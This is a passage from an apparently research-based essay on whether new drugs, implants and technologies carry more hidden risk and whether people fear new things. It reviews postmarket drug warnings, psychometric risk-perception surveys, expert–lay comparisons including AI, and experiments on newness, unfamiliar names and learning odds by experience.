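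The definition matters even more in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026). It covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved by a faster route from 2011 to 2020. The agency took some kind of safety action on 69% of them, usually by adding a less prominent warning to the label. Only 11.5% received a new boxed warning, and 3.8% left the market for safety reasons. That last figure is close to the 4.2% of drugs approved in Canada from 1990 to 2009 that were later withdrawn, mostly for safety reasons, according to *How safe are new drugs?*

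A new warning can concern a danger that was already known. For monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs made from immune-system proteins, *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* counts 19 boxed warnings added after approval. Only five concerned a danger that the label had not already warned about. Sometimes the evidence existed before approval. In trials of alosetron, a bowel drug, some patients developed inflammation from poor blood flow to the colon. The FDA still approved the drug, and the same problem led to its withdrawal within a year.

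Haste seems to matter for drugs, as it did for rockets. A BMJ commentary on the study by Downing and colleagues reports that the rate of later safety problems was 2.2 times as high for drugs with accelerated approval, and 1.9 times as high for those approved within 60 days of the FDA's deadline. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after a 1992 law to speed up reviews had acquired a boxed warning or been withdrawn within 16 years, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. The study could not establish that the law caused the increase.

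The evidence is mixed on whether drugs that work in a new way are more dangerous. The BMJ commentary reports no difference in safety problems after approval between the first drug of its kind and later drugs of the same kind. But Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, studied drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and found more reports of serious adverse reactions to the novel ones, even after adjusting for how many people took them. However, doctors may be more likely to report a reaction when the drug is unfamiliar.

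A longer record of use, which in effect extends a drug's trial, does seem to help. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, found that drugs with more years of use abroad before reaching the United States had fewer problems after approval there.

### The missing comparison with old drugs

These percentages don't show that new drugs are riskier than old ones. That would require knowing how often drugs that have been on sale for many years acquire serious warnings. Such drugs do acquire them. The Hospitalist reports that in a later study of 748 drugs by Lasser and others, half of the boxed warnings appeared only after 12 years on the market, and at least one drug was withdrawn after 30 years.

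The 2002 figures allow a rough comparison between new and older drugs. If 20 of every 100 new drugs run into serious trouble within 25 years, half of them in the first seven, about 90 will reach their seventh year without any. Ten of those 90, or 11%, will run into trouble later. A new drug is therefore about twice as likely as a seven-year-old drug with a clean label to have a serious unrecognized danger.

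That does not make the new drug twice as harmful. Its dangers were present from the first day, and doctors learn about them over time. The older drug may also have worse known side effects. Suppose each drug's known side effects seriously harm 1 patient in 500, and an unrecognized danger, if there is one, seriously harms 1 in 5,000. The expected rate of serious harm is then about 1% higher for the new drug. If the unrecognized danger harmed 1 patient in 100, the difference would be about 29%. But a trial of 1,000 patients would rarely miss a serious harm that common unless it was delayed or looked like an ordinary illness.

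### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Studies of products that went wrong leave out false alarms, in which people fear something that turns out to be safe. Critics of precaution have published long lists of such cases. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 of them, building on a 2007 article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

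The researchers found the cases by searching for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry and campaign groups. A few books critical of regulation supplied most of the examples. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and scientists now had at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not real. The researchers relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then national reviews, then their own reading of the literature.

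| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. The low number is striking because the critics presumably chose their best examples. But it depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. If all 32 undecided risks proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of the list. If the 11 cases in which regulators never acted were harmless too, the share would be 53%.

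The label "real risk" is also broad. Acid rain qualifies because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although a US government assessment had found no known harm to most forests. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in 2007 that the criteria could classify a risk as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently but stand by the main finding.

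The list isn't a random sample of the things people have feared, so it can't show what share of fears are unfounded. Many of the cases, such as radon gas in houses and a cholera outbreak in Peru, also have nothing to do with new technology. Two of the four accepted false alarms, swine flu in people and a blight in corn, were diseases that officials expected to return on a large scale. Saccharin was almost a century old when American regulators required a warning label in 1977, after it had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it doesn't cause bladder cancer in humans.

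### Two fears that the evidence did not bear out

The fourth false alarm, food irradiation, comes closest to a fear of something new. Swedish producers had irradiated strawberries in 1916, but American regulators first allowed the process in 1963, for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission for the bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no further uses until the 1980s.

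By 1982, more than 400 animal studies had tested irradiated food. The FDA judged that only five met modern standards well enough to support safety on their own, but a 1981 World Health Organization review had found food irradiated at the usual doses safe to eat, and later international reviews agreed. Much of this evidence comes from feeding experiments because many shoppers refused to buy irradiated food and few people ate it regularly.

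The MMR vaccine, against measles, mumps and rubella, has been used for much longer. Britain had been giving it to children for ten years when Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in 1998. Parents or doctors recalled that the first signs of autism had appeared within two weeks of vaccination. When a country vaccinates nearly all its children at about the age when autism becomes noticeable, some cases will appear soon after vaccination by chance. Large studies that compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children found no link, and in 2004 ten of the paper's authors withdrew their support for its findings.

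Hansen and Tickner exclude the MMR scare from their four false alarms because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Parents were alarmed anyway, and vaccination rates in Britain fell. The scare is a clear example of people overestimating a technology's dangers, but not necessarily of bias against new things, since the vaccine had been in use for a decade.

### How much to add for a new implant or drug

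For a new hip or knee with no results of its own, a reasonable estimate of the revision rate would be between that of a typical established model and about a third higher. The comparison of knees with their predecessors supports the low end of that range, and the review of five innovations supports the high end. An analyst who knows the design can make a better estimate. A hip with an interchangeable neck warranted a much larger increase than a knee shaped for women, because the neck added a joint between metal parts that could wear or corrode.

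A new drug is perhaps twice as likely to have an unrecognized serious danger as a drug with seven clean years on the market, but the increase in expected harm is usually much smaller. Both adjustments correct the estimate, and any extra caution should be part of the surgeon's or doctor's decision.

These adjustments don't carry over to every new technology. Fewer than 5% of hip replacements typically need revision within ten years, according to *Understanding the uptake of new hip replacement implants in the UK*. A new implant can prevent at most 5 failures in 100 but could add many more, so a change is more likely to do serious damage than to bring a large improvement. A technology that replaces something dangerous has more room to improve on it. Waymo's cars, for example, had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

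Drugs and implants also reach the market only after some testing, and many are variations on products that doctors already understand. Engineers had far less experience to draw on with early rockets, which failed about three times as often in their first five launches as in later ones. Implants and drugs usually harm patients one at a time, so a registry of failed hip implants can't help an analyst estimate the chance that a new technology will harm thousands of people at once.

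## What surveys show about lay and expert views of new hazards

People may raise their risk estimates for new technologies by more than the records of rockets, implants and drugs justify. Psychologists have been asking people to rate hazards since the 1970s, and the ratings give surprisingly little support to the common claim that people fear what is new. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, for example, says that uncertainty explains the "widespread fear of new technologies".

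### Thirty hazards and nine qualities

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a survey of 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, smoking, vaccinations and nuclear power. Participants who judged risk gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant an item was twenty times as risky as the least risky one.

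Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or care can prevent it, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, how much people dread it, and how likely an accident is to be fatal. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in 2013 and compared the results in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

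Many of the nine ratings overlap. For instance, people tend to rate the activities they consider voluntary as controllable and well understood too. *Factor analysis* replaces overlapping scales with fewer, combined ones. The researchers average the ratings for each activity and calculate how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the 30 activities. The first factor is the weighted combination of scales that accounts for the most variation. The second is the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. A scale's *loading* is its correlation with a factor, from −1 to 1.

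Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013. The researchers came to call them *unknown risk* and *dread risk*. These are the loadings of seven of the nine qualities:

| Quality | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
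| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In both surveys, newness is one of the qualities grouped under the factor called unknown risk. A factor shows which qualities tend to go together, and a hazard can score high on one without seeming dangerous. Food colouring scored high on unknown risk, but the League members ranked it 26th of 30 items for riskiness.

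### How well newness predicts perceived risk

Among the League members, the correlation between a hazard's newness rating and its perceived risk was 0.05, compared with 0.64 for dread. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein combined the League members' answers with those of students and members of a business club, 95 people in all. The correlation with perceived risk was again 0.05 for newness, compared with 0.30 for the potential to kill many people at once, 0.68 for dread and 0.71 for the chance that an accident would be fatal.

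Based on squared correlations, dread ratings predicted 46% of the variation in perceived risk, while newness ratings predicted about 0.25%. The newness scale ran from new to old, so the correlation of 0.05 means that older hazards were rated very slightly riskier. With only 30 hazards, though, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, so newness could have a moderate effect in either direction.

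Slovic and colleagues also checked whether people who found a particular hazard less familiar rated it as riskier than other people did. For nuclear power, they did not. The correlation between familiarity and perceived risk was −0.01, compared with 0.24 for dread and 0.37 for the chance of death. The familiarity correlation averaged −0.09 across all 30 hazards, a very weak link between unfamiliarity and higher perceived risk. Noise in individual ratings pushes such correlations towards zero, and they are also uninformative if nearly everyone agrees that a technology is new.

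People could still add something for newness even though the overall correlation is close to zero. Most of the newer items on the list were fairly mild, such as food colouring, spray cans and contraceptives, while the older ones included handguns, alcohol and smoking. Suppose people think a typical old item deserves a score of 40 and a typical new one 30, but then add 10 points to anything new. Both groups will then average 40, and the correlation will be zero. To detect the extra 10 points, a researcher has to compare new and old hazards that are otherwise alike.

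### What changed by 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber used the same 30 hazards as the 1978 study and recruited participants from across the United States through an online labour market. After they removed people who had not read the instructions, 75 remained, of whom 33 judged risk. Those 33 ranked the hazards much as participants had in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

In the averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published, newness again correlates only weakly with perceived risk, and in the opposite direction from the common claim. Older hazards seemed riskier, with a correlation of 0.28, while the correlation between dread and perceived risk was 0.66. The great exception was nuclear power, which participants rated as the newest item on the list and the second riskiest, after handguns. Without it, the correlation between age and perceived risk rises to 0.48. Dropping a case after seeing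 the data calls for caution, but nuclear power alone evidently does much to create the impression that newness and fear go together.

Newness had a larger effect when Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine qualities at once to predict perceived risk. With the other eight qualities held constant, each point towards "new" on the seven-point scale added 14.4 points of perceived risk, and the hazards' average risk scores ranged from 17 to 77. Taken at face value, this coefficient means people find the newer of two otherwise similar hazards considerably riskier.

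However, the list contains few pairs of hazards that differ only in newness. The people exposed to newer hazards nearly always understood them less well (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.86), and in the model each point towards "not known" lowered perceived risk by 17.3 points. A hazard one point newer and one point less understood would therefore seem 2.9 points *less* risky. Because the model has nine overlapping predictors and only 30 hazards, replacing a few hazards could change the separate coefficients a good deal. The model also implies that people find a hazard riskier when they can control it, which is hard to believe as a general rule.

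When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the two factors instead of the nine separate qualities, hazards that scored higher on dread seemed riskier, and those that scored higher on unknown risk seemed less risky by about the same amount. The same survey ratings therefore produced one result in favour of the common claim and one against it.

In the 1978 survey, nuclear power was an extreme case on both dread and unknown risk. By the 2013 survey, it had fallen to tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk but still had the highest dread rating. Its place in the risk ranking fell only from first to second. If newness had been the main source of the fear, nuclear power should have dropped much further in that ranking as it became familiar.

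People became more accepting of the hazards as a whole. The share of judgements that a hazard should be safer fell from half in 1978 to about a quarter in 2013. Familiarity may have contributed, but many of the activities had also become safer, and the League members may have had stricter standards than the online participants.

### Two later replications

Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, surveyed a larger group of 382 people about 24 activities, nine of them related to modern concerns such as global warming and fake news. Unknown risk and dread risk appeared again in the averaged ratings, so the two factors were not specific to the original list. The pattern was weaker in individual people's ratings. The result confirms which qualities people group together, but it doesn't show that unknown hazards seem riskier to them, since the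 same grouping appeared in 2013, when unknown hazards seemed less risky.

The other replication concerned the relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, a part of the original survey that does not bear directly on newness. As Chambers (2022) reports in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, the scientific review service Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted the plan for it in June 2022, before the researchers had collected their data. A University of Hong Kong thesis on the project, Frank's *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link* (2022), describes the replication's target as a negative correlation, but the 1978 researchers reported little systematic relationship. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found none, while Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found a very strong negative correlation in individual ratings.

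Toby Wise, one of the reviewers, calculated that a survey of the plan's 14 main hazards could reliably detect a correlation, including one with newness, only if it was about 0.68 or more, however many people took part. Surveys of this kind compare averages across hazards, so adding participants makes each average more precise but doesn't add more hazards to compare. A better test of whether people fear new things would need a much longer list that included dangerous new technologies and harmless old ones.

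### Accidents as signals

A technology's newness seems to affect how people react to an accident more than how risky they think the technology is beforehand. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody immediately, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths. It still led to stricter regulation, made reactors more expensive and reduced the operation of existing ones around the world. Slovic and colleagues argue that people took the accident as a signal that engineers did not understand the technology well enough to control it.

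In one study, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. Some involved familiar processes, such as a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people. Others might reveal a wider problem, such as a steering failure in a new model of car that kills three. The number of deaths determined how much suffering the women thought an accident would cause, but was unrelated to how worried they would be or how much effort they thought should go into preventing another one. Their ratings of worry and effort depended on how much the accident revealed about the hazard.

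In a second study, 78 students considered 30 hazards that varied widely in dread and unknown risk. For each hazard, they imagined an accident that killed one or two people and rated how far it would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents to come. This "signal potential" had a correlation of 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two factors combined. Unknown risk was the better single predictor of signal potential, although it had done little to raise perceived risk in the other surveys.

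It is statistically sensible to be much more disturbed by an accident with a new technology than by one with a familiar technology, because a single accident changes the expected rate more when there is little earlier evidence. Suppose a bus network has had 1,000 fatal accidents in a billion trips, or 1 per million. A new kind of shuttle has the same expected rate, but the evidence for that rate carries only as much weight as a record of 0.1 accidents in 100,000 trips. Each then has one fatal accident in its next 100,000 trips. The expected rate for the buses stays at about 1 per million, while the rate for the shuttle rises to 1.1 accidents in 200,000 trips, or 5.5 per million.

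The same reasoning does not support a higher estimate before the accident. The shuttle has about a 93% chance of completing the 100,000 trips without a fatal accident, which would halve its expected rate to 0.5 per million. Weighted by their probabilities, the large rise after an accident and the smaller fall without one average out to the original 1 per million. Anyone who raises the estimate now because an accident would be alarming, and again when the accident happens, counts the same evidence twice. Someone who reacts strongly to accidents should also be reassured fairly quickly by trips that go well. The signal studies did not include questions about such trips.

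People can also disagree about what an accident shows. After Three Mile Island, some people thought the accident had shown that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others were reassured that the safety systems had contained the damage. Both groups treated the accident as evidence, and a survey of how alarming it seemed can't determine which conclusion was correct.

### How experts ranked the same hazards

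Slovic and colleagues also gave the list of 30 hazards to a group of experts in risk assessment. A rank of 1 means the riskiest:

| Hazard | League members | Students | Business club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Contraceptives | 20 | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
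| Food preservatives | 25 | 12 | 28 | 14 |

Of the eight items that people in 2013 rated as the newest, the experts had ranked six as riskier than the League members did, including vaccinations, antibiotics and pesticides. The League members had ranked the other two, nuclear power and spray cans, as riskier than the experts did. The famous gap over nuclear power therefore doesn't show that the public generally fears new technologies more than experts do.

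The experts seem to have used "risk" to mean deaths per year. *Rating the Risks*, an account of the same surveys, reports that the experts' scores closely followed the best estimates of annual deaths for the 25 hazards that had them, and were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, including newness and dread. The lay groups' scores were only moderately related to annual deaths. Ignorance does not fully explain this, because when researchers asked lay people to estimate deaths instead of risk, their answers were closer to the technical estimates.

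When asked how many deaths each hazard would cause in an especially bad year, almost 40% of the lay respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, and it put the odds against one that bad in the next year at about 2 million to 1. *Rating the Risks* concludes that this disagreement about disasters explains much or all of why people rated nuclear power as so much riskier than its annual deaths would suggest.

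X-rays also expose people to radiation, but the lay groups ranked them as less risky than nuclear power. They rated X-rays as more familiar, but also as more voluntary, less dreaded and less likely to kill many people at once. Any of these differences could account for the lower ranking. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) suggests that people may fear nuclear power because they associate it with nuclear weapons, which would have little to do with the technology's age.

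### Doubts about the expert–lay gap

Later researchers questioned whether experts and the public differ as much as the nuclear example suggests. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed all nine studies that had compared the two. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from other people, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the more recent ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits known to affect risk ratings. If a survey compares highly paid engineers with the general population, and highly paid people tend to rate most hazards as less risky, the engineers will give lower ratings whether or not their training has taught them anything about the hazard.

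Evidence on accuracy was scarce partly because few studies had tested it. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reports that only one earlier study had compared expert and lay judgements of the size of risks with actual death rates. In that study, a mixed group of 15 experts was more accurate than the public. Wright and colleagues ran a second test with university students and insurance underwriters, who assess the risk of death for a living. They asked directly how often various life-threatening events kill people, so that participants could not interpret "risk" in some other way.

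The underwriters did slightly better than the students on several measures. Both groups overestimated the chance of dying from a given condition and underestimated how much more likely one cause of death was than another, but they ranked the causes quite well. The test used events familiar enough to have reliable death rates, so it can't show whether underwriters would do any better than students with a hazard that has no record.

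Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, pointed to self-selection. People who fear radiation rarely apply to work at a nuclear power station, so the staff may have been less worried than average before they learned anything about reactors. Their low risk ratings would then reflect their prior attitudes as well as their knowledge. A single survey of experts and laypeople cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people from before their training until after it.

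### Nanotechnology and AI

Experts on a new technology are sometimes more worried about it than the public. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared American nanotechnology researchers with the public in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007). Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. The researchers were more concerned than the public that it might cause new kinds of pollution and new health problems. People who choose to work on a technology should be less worried about it than others, so self-selection can't explain the difference.

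Experts are more optimistic than the public about artificial intelligence overall. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The two groups were much closer on some specific dangers. For example, about two thirds of the public and 70% of the experts were highly concerned that people would get inaccurate information from AI.

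The experts in that survey were 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Selecting experts this way is a sensible way to find people who know how AI systems work, but it favours those who have chosen to build or study them. Labour economists might know more about whether AI will destroy jobs, and security specialists more about how criminals will use it. A different choice of experts could widen or close the gap with the public.

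### Whether either group is right

*Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic's widely cited summary of these surveys, presents the research as a way to anticipate public reactions and help experts and lay people communicate. The surveys were not designed to find out which group is right, and their risk scores have no units that anyone could check against a count of deaths. If a League member gives nuclear power a score of 200 because an accident could make a region uninhabitable, and an expert gives it 20 because it kills few people in a normal year, both may be correct about what they are rating.

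Checking for bias requires a question with a measurable answer, such as the number of deaths a hazard causes. When Slovic and colleagues asked students and League members about 41 causes of death, the errors were large but not obviously related to how new the hazard was. People tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. They thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, although strokes killed 11 times as many. Their estimates closely followed the number of deaths reported in newspapers, even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. These results suggest that heavy coverage of a technology's accidents will make it seem more dangerous than it is, whether it is new or old.

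Experts have made the opposite mistake of underestimating what they don't know. In another experiment, people saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how many failures had causes that were not shown. In one version, researchers removed major branches such as the ignition system, which should have raised the estimate for "all other problems" about sixfold, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly as everyone else. In a separate study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

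Such overconfidence matters most when a design is new and engineers have not yet learned from its failures what the diagram leaves out. About 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, according to Slovic and colleagues, yet in 1980 engineers typically did not calculate a new dam's probability of failure. For nuclear power, Slovic and colleagues declined to say whether the public or the experts were closer to the truth, because vivid images of disaster could have made the public's estimates too high and unexamined ways of failing could have made the experts' too low.

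## What experiments show about newness and judgement

Experiments can isolate the effect of age better than surveys can, because an experimenter can show everyone the same unfamiliar thing and tell some of them that it is older. A survey can't vary the age of nuclear power while keeping everything else about it the same. These experiments tend to find that people prefer the thing when they are told it is older, though few of them measure how dangerous people think it is. In other experiments people learn about a risk by taking it, and they often act as though a rare outcome hardly matters.

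### The same thing with a different age

The University of Arkansas's *Longer is Better?* describes five experiments by Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall (2010) on how something's stated age affects people's judgement of it. In one, participants read descriptions of acupuncture that differed only in how long the practice had existed. The older it seemed, the better they rated it. That could be sound reasoning, because a useless treatment might be expected to die out. The researchers therefore turned to things whose quality anyone could judge directly. People found a painting and an oak tree more pleasing when they thought they were older. In the last experiment, everyone tasted the same chocolate, but half were told that the brand had been on sale for 3 years and the other half that it had been on sale for 73. The second group liked it more, and nobody in either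 group gave the brand's age as a reason.

These experiments measured liking, and a person can prefer an old brand of chocolate without thinking a new one is more dangerous. They show that age affects people's opinions even when it provides no useful information, but not how much it changes their estimates of harm.

Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, came closer to the question by asking about technology. In the first of their four studies, which had 2,454 participants in total, they varied the reported age of an unfamiliar technology. People viewed it more favourably if it seemed to date from before they were born. The other three studies were not experiments of this kind, but they found that people's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. A person's birth date is a poor guide to a technology's safety, because people of different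 ages are judging the same operating record. A machine invented 40 years ago would seem newer to a 60-year-old than to a 20-year-old, though its record is the same for both.

Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, found that people who had experience with a new technology were less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

According to *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016), people who resist change favoured long-standing things, while people who welcome change rated them less favourably than newer ones. Any average preference for older things therefore depends partly on who takes part in the study. A company's engineers may be more likely than the public to welcome change, so the two groups could lean in opposite directions before looking at any evidence.

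### Food additives with awkward names

Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, asked people about the danger of invented food additives. The additives had 12-letter names, five of them fairly easy to pronounce, such as Magnalroxate, and five hard, such as Hnegripitrom. Song and Schwarz reasoned that people find familiar words easy to read, and so mistake ease of reading for familiarity. None of the additives existed, so all were equally new, but the hard names should have made some feel newer.

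Twenty students rated how harmful each additive was, from 1 to 7. The hard names averaged 4.12 and the easy ones 3.70. In a second study, 15 students gave the hard names an average harm rating of 4.76 and the easy ones 3.68. They also rated the additives with hard names as newer (4.72 versus 3.69), and this difference statistically accounted for part of the difference in harm ratings. In a third study, 35 students rated amusement-park rides. Rides with hard names, such as Vaiveahtoishi, seemed more likely to make a rider sick than those with easy names, such as Chunta, but also more exciting. The higher excitement ratings suggest that the students were not simply giving worse ratings to names they disliked.

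The studies were small, and having so few names was a bigger problem than having so few students. With only five names of each kind, something other than its awkwardness could have made Hnegripitrom sound harmful. Testing more students would have measured the reaction to those ten names more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown whether other awkward names have the same effect.

Bahník and Vranka (2017) tested this in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, and Bahník's doctoral thesis gives the details. In one study, 572 people rated names drawn at random from the ten originals and 50 new ones. Harder names seemed significantly more harmful among the originals, but not among the new ones. Another study, with 186 people in the Czech Republic, also measured perceived newness. The table shows how much each rating rose for every extra point of difficulty in pronouncing a name:

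| Names | Perceived newness | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 original names | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 40 new names | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Awkward names made the additives seem newer in both sets, but more harmful only in the original one. This is evidence against a general rule that whatever feels new also feels dangerous, but it doesn't exclude a small effect. The 95% range for the last figure runs from −0.06 to 0.11. If each point of perceived newness added 0.4 points of perceived harm, the figure would have been 0.08, within that range.

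Bahník and Vranka also repeated the amusement-park study, with 950 people and 206 names. Harder names seemed riskier, but they were usually longer. The longest names, with 13 letters, scored about 0.7 points higher for risk than the shortest, with 6. Once the researchers allowed for length, difficulty made no difference. In the original study, every hard name had been longer than every easy one.

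Bahník also asked people directly whether a familiar name was a sign of less danger or more, on a scale from 1 to 6 with a midpoint of 3.5. For medicines the average answer was 2.31, so people tended to take familiarity as a sign of safety. For poisons it was 4.64 and for serial killers 5.11, presumably because people hear most about the worst ones. For nuclear power plants it was 3.51, almost exactly neutral. People seem to interpret familiarity differently for different kinds of thing, which may be one reason the surveys found so little connection between newness and perceived risk.

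### Learning the odds by trying

In the additive experiments, people judged a thing from a description. People who use a technology also learn from what happens to them, which can lead to a different mistake. *Decisions From Experience and Statistical Probabilities* (Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig, 2009) reviews the research that followed a 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev.

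In that experiment, some people read a description of two gambles. One paid 4 points with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, and the other paid 3 points for certain. Only 36% chose the first, with its 20% chance of getting nothing. Other people saw the same gambles as two unlabelled boxes on a screen. They had to discover what each box paid by clicking on it, as often as they liked, before making one choice that counted. Of these, 88% chose the first gamble. Across six pairs of gambles, the share choosing a given option differed between the two groups by 36 percentage points on average.

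Much of this gap comes from small samples. People typically clicked about seven times on each box. With seven clicks, about one person in five would never see the 20% outcome, and 58% would see it in fewer than 20% of their clicks. With the same number of clicks, 93% of people would never see a 1 in 100 harm, and they may then treat it as impossible.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some of it remained when they removed almost all the sampling error. The experiments that Hau and colleagues review give an idea of how much:

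| What the researchers did about unlucky samples | Gap with free sampling | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Made everyone draw 100 times | 27 points | 15 points |
| Showed 80 draws that matched the true odds | 31 points | 19 points |
| Described to one person exactly what another had drawn | 24 points | 5 to 6 points |

Between about a quarter and three fifths of the gap remained. The third method leaves the least, and it is the most direct because it gives both people the same information. Some researchers think none of the gap remains. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, reanalysed two data sets and ran three new experiments. After controlling for biased samples, they consistently found a gap in the opposite direction.

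### When the estimate is high and the choice is bold

In an experiment with 121 students, Barron and Ursino (2013, *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*) removed sampling error by having some participants draw every ball from two boxes of 100, one at a time. These participants could keep a tally on paper. The boxes were then refilled, and participants chose one to draw from for real money. One box offered a long shot, such as a 10% chance of $40, and the other offered a smaller but more likely prize. Of those who had drawn the balls, 38% chose the long shot, compared with 56% of those who had only read the odds. The first group seemed to give the winning balls less weight, even though they knew exactly how many there were.

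That experiment concerned rare prizes, and a second one concerned rare losses. In it, 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and pressing a button that carried a 15% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise no loss. After each choice they saw the results of both options. In the second half of the experiment they pressed the risky button 80% of the time. When asked how likely the next large loss was, they answered 27% on average, although such losses had come up only about 16% of the time.

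The students estimated that they would lose an average of 5.4 points per press of the risky button, well above the 3 points they could have lost for certain. They overestimated the danger and took the risk anyway. The true average loss was the same for both buttons, so pressing the risky one was not a mistake in itself. A strong dislike of sure losses could explain some of the result, which needs repeating because the experiment used only 24 students and one sequence of losses.

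Still, the experiment shows why inferring a risk estimate from behaviour can be misleading. A factory manager who runs a new machine without a guard may think an accident is unlikely, or may think it fairly likely and run the machine anyway. A higher estimate of the risk would correct the error only in the first case.

### Warnings that arrive late

Safe experience can also weaken the effect of a warning. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) describes three experiments in which students chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $15 loss each time. Before they began, half the students read a warning that gave the exact odds. The other half read it after 50 choices and were told that the odds had been the same from the start.

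From the 51st choice onwards, both groups had read the same warning. In the second experiment, which had 67 participants, both had also seen what each button paid on all of the first 50 turns. Yet the students who had been playing before they read the warning chose the risky button 80% of the time, compared with 53% for those who read it first. A third experiment postponed any loss until the end, so that having suffered a loss could not affect anyone's choices. The figures there were 71% and 46%.

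Fifty safe turns were no reason to discount the warning. The students had been told that the odds of a loss were 1 in 1,000 on each turn, which gives a 95% chance of getting through 50 turns without one. Barron and colleagues attribute some of the difference to habit, because people tended to repeat their recent choices. But they calculate that 70% to 90% of it arose because a warning influenced people more when it came first.

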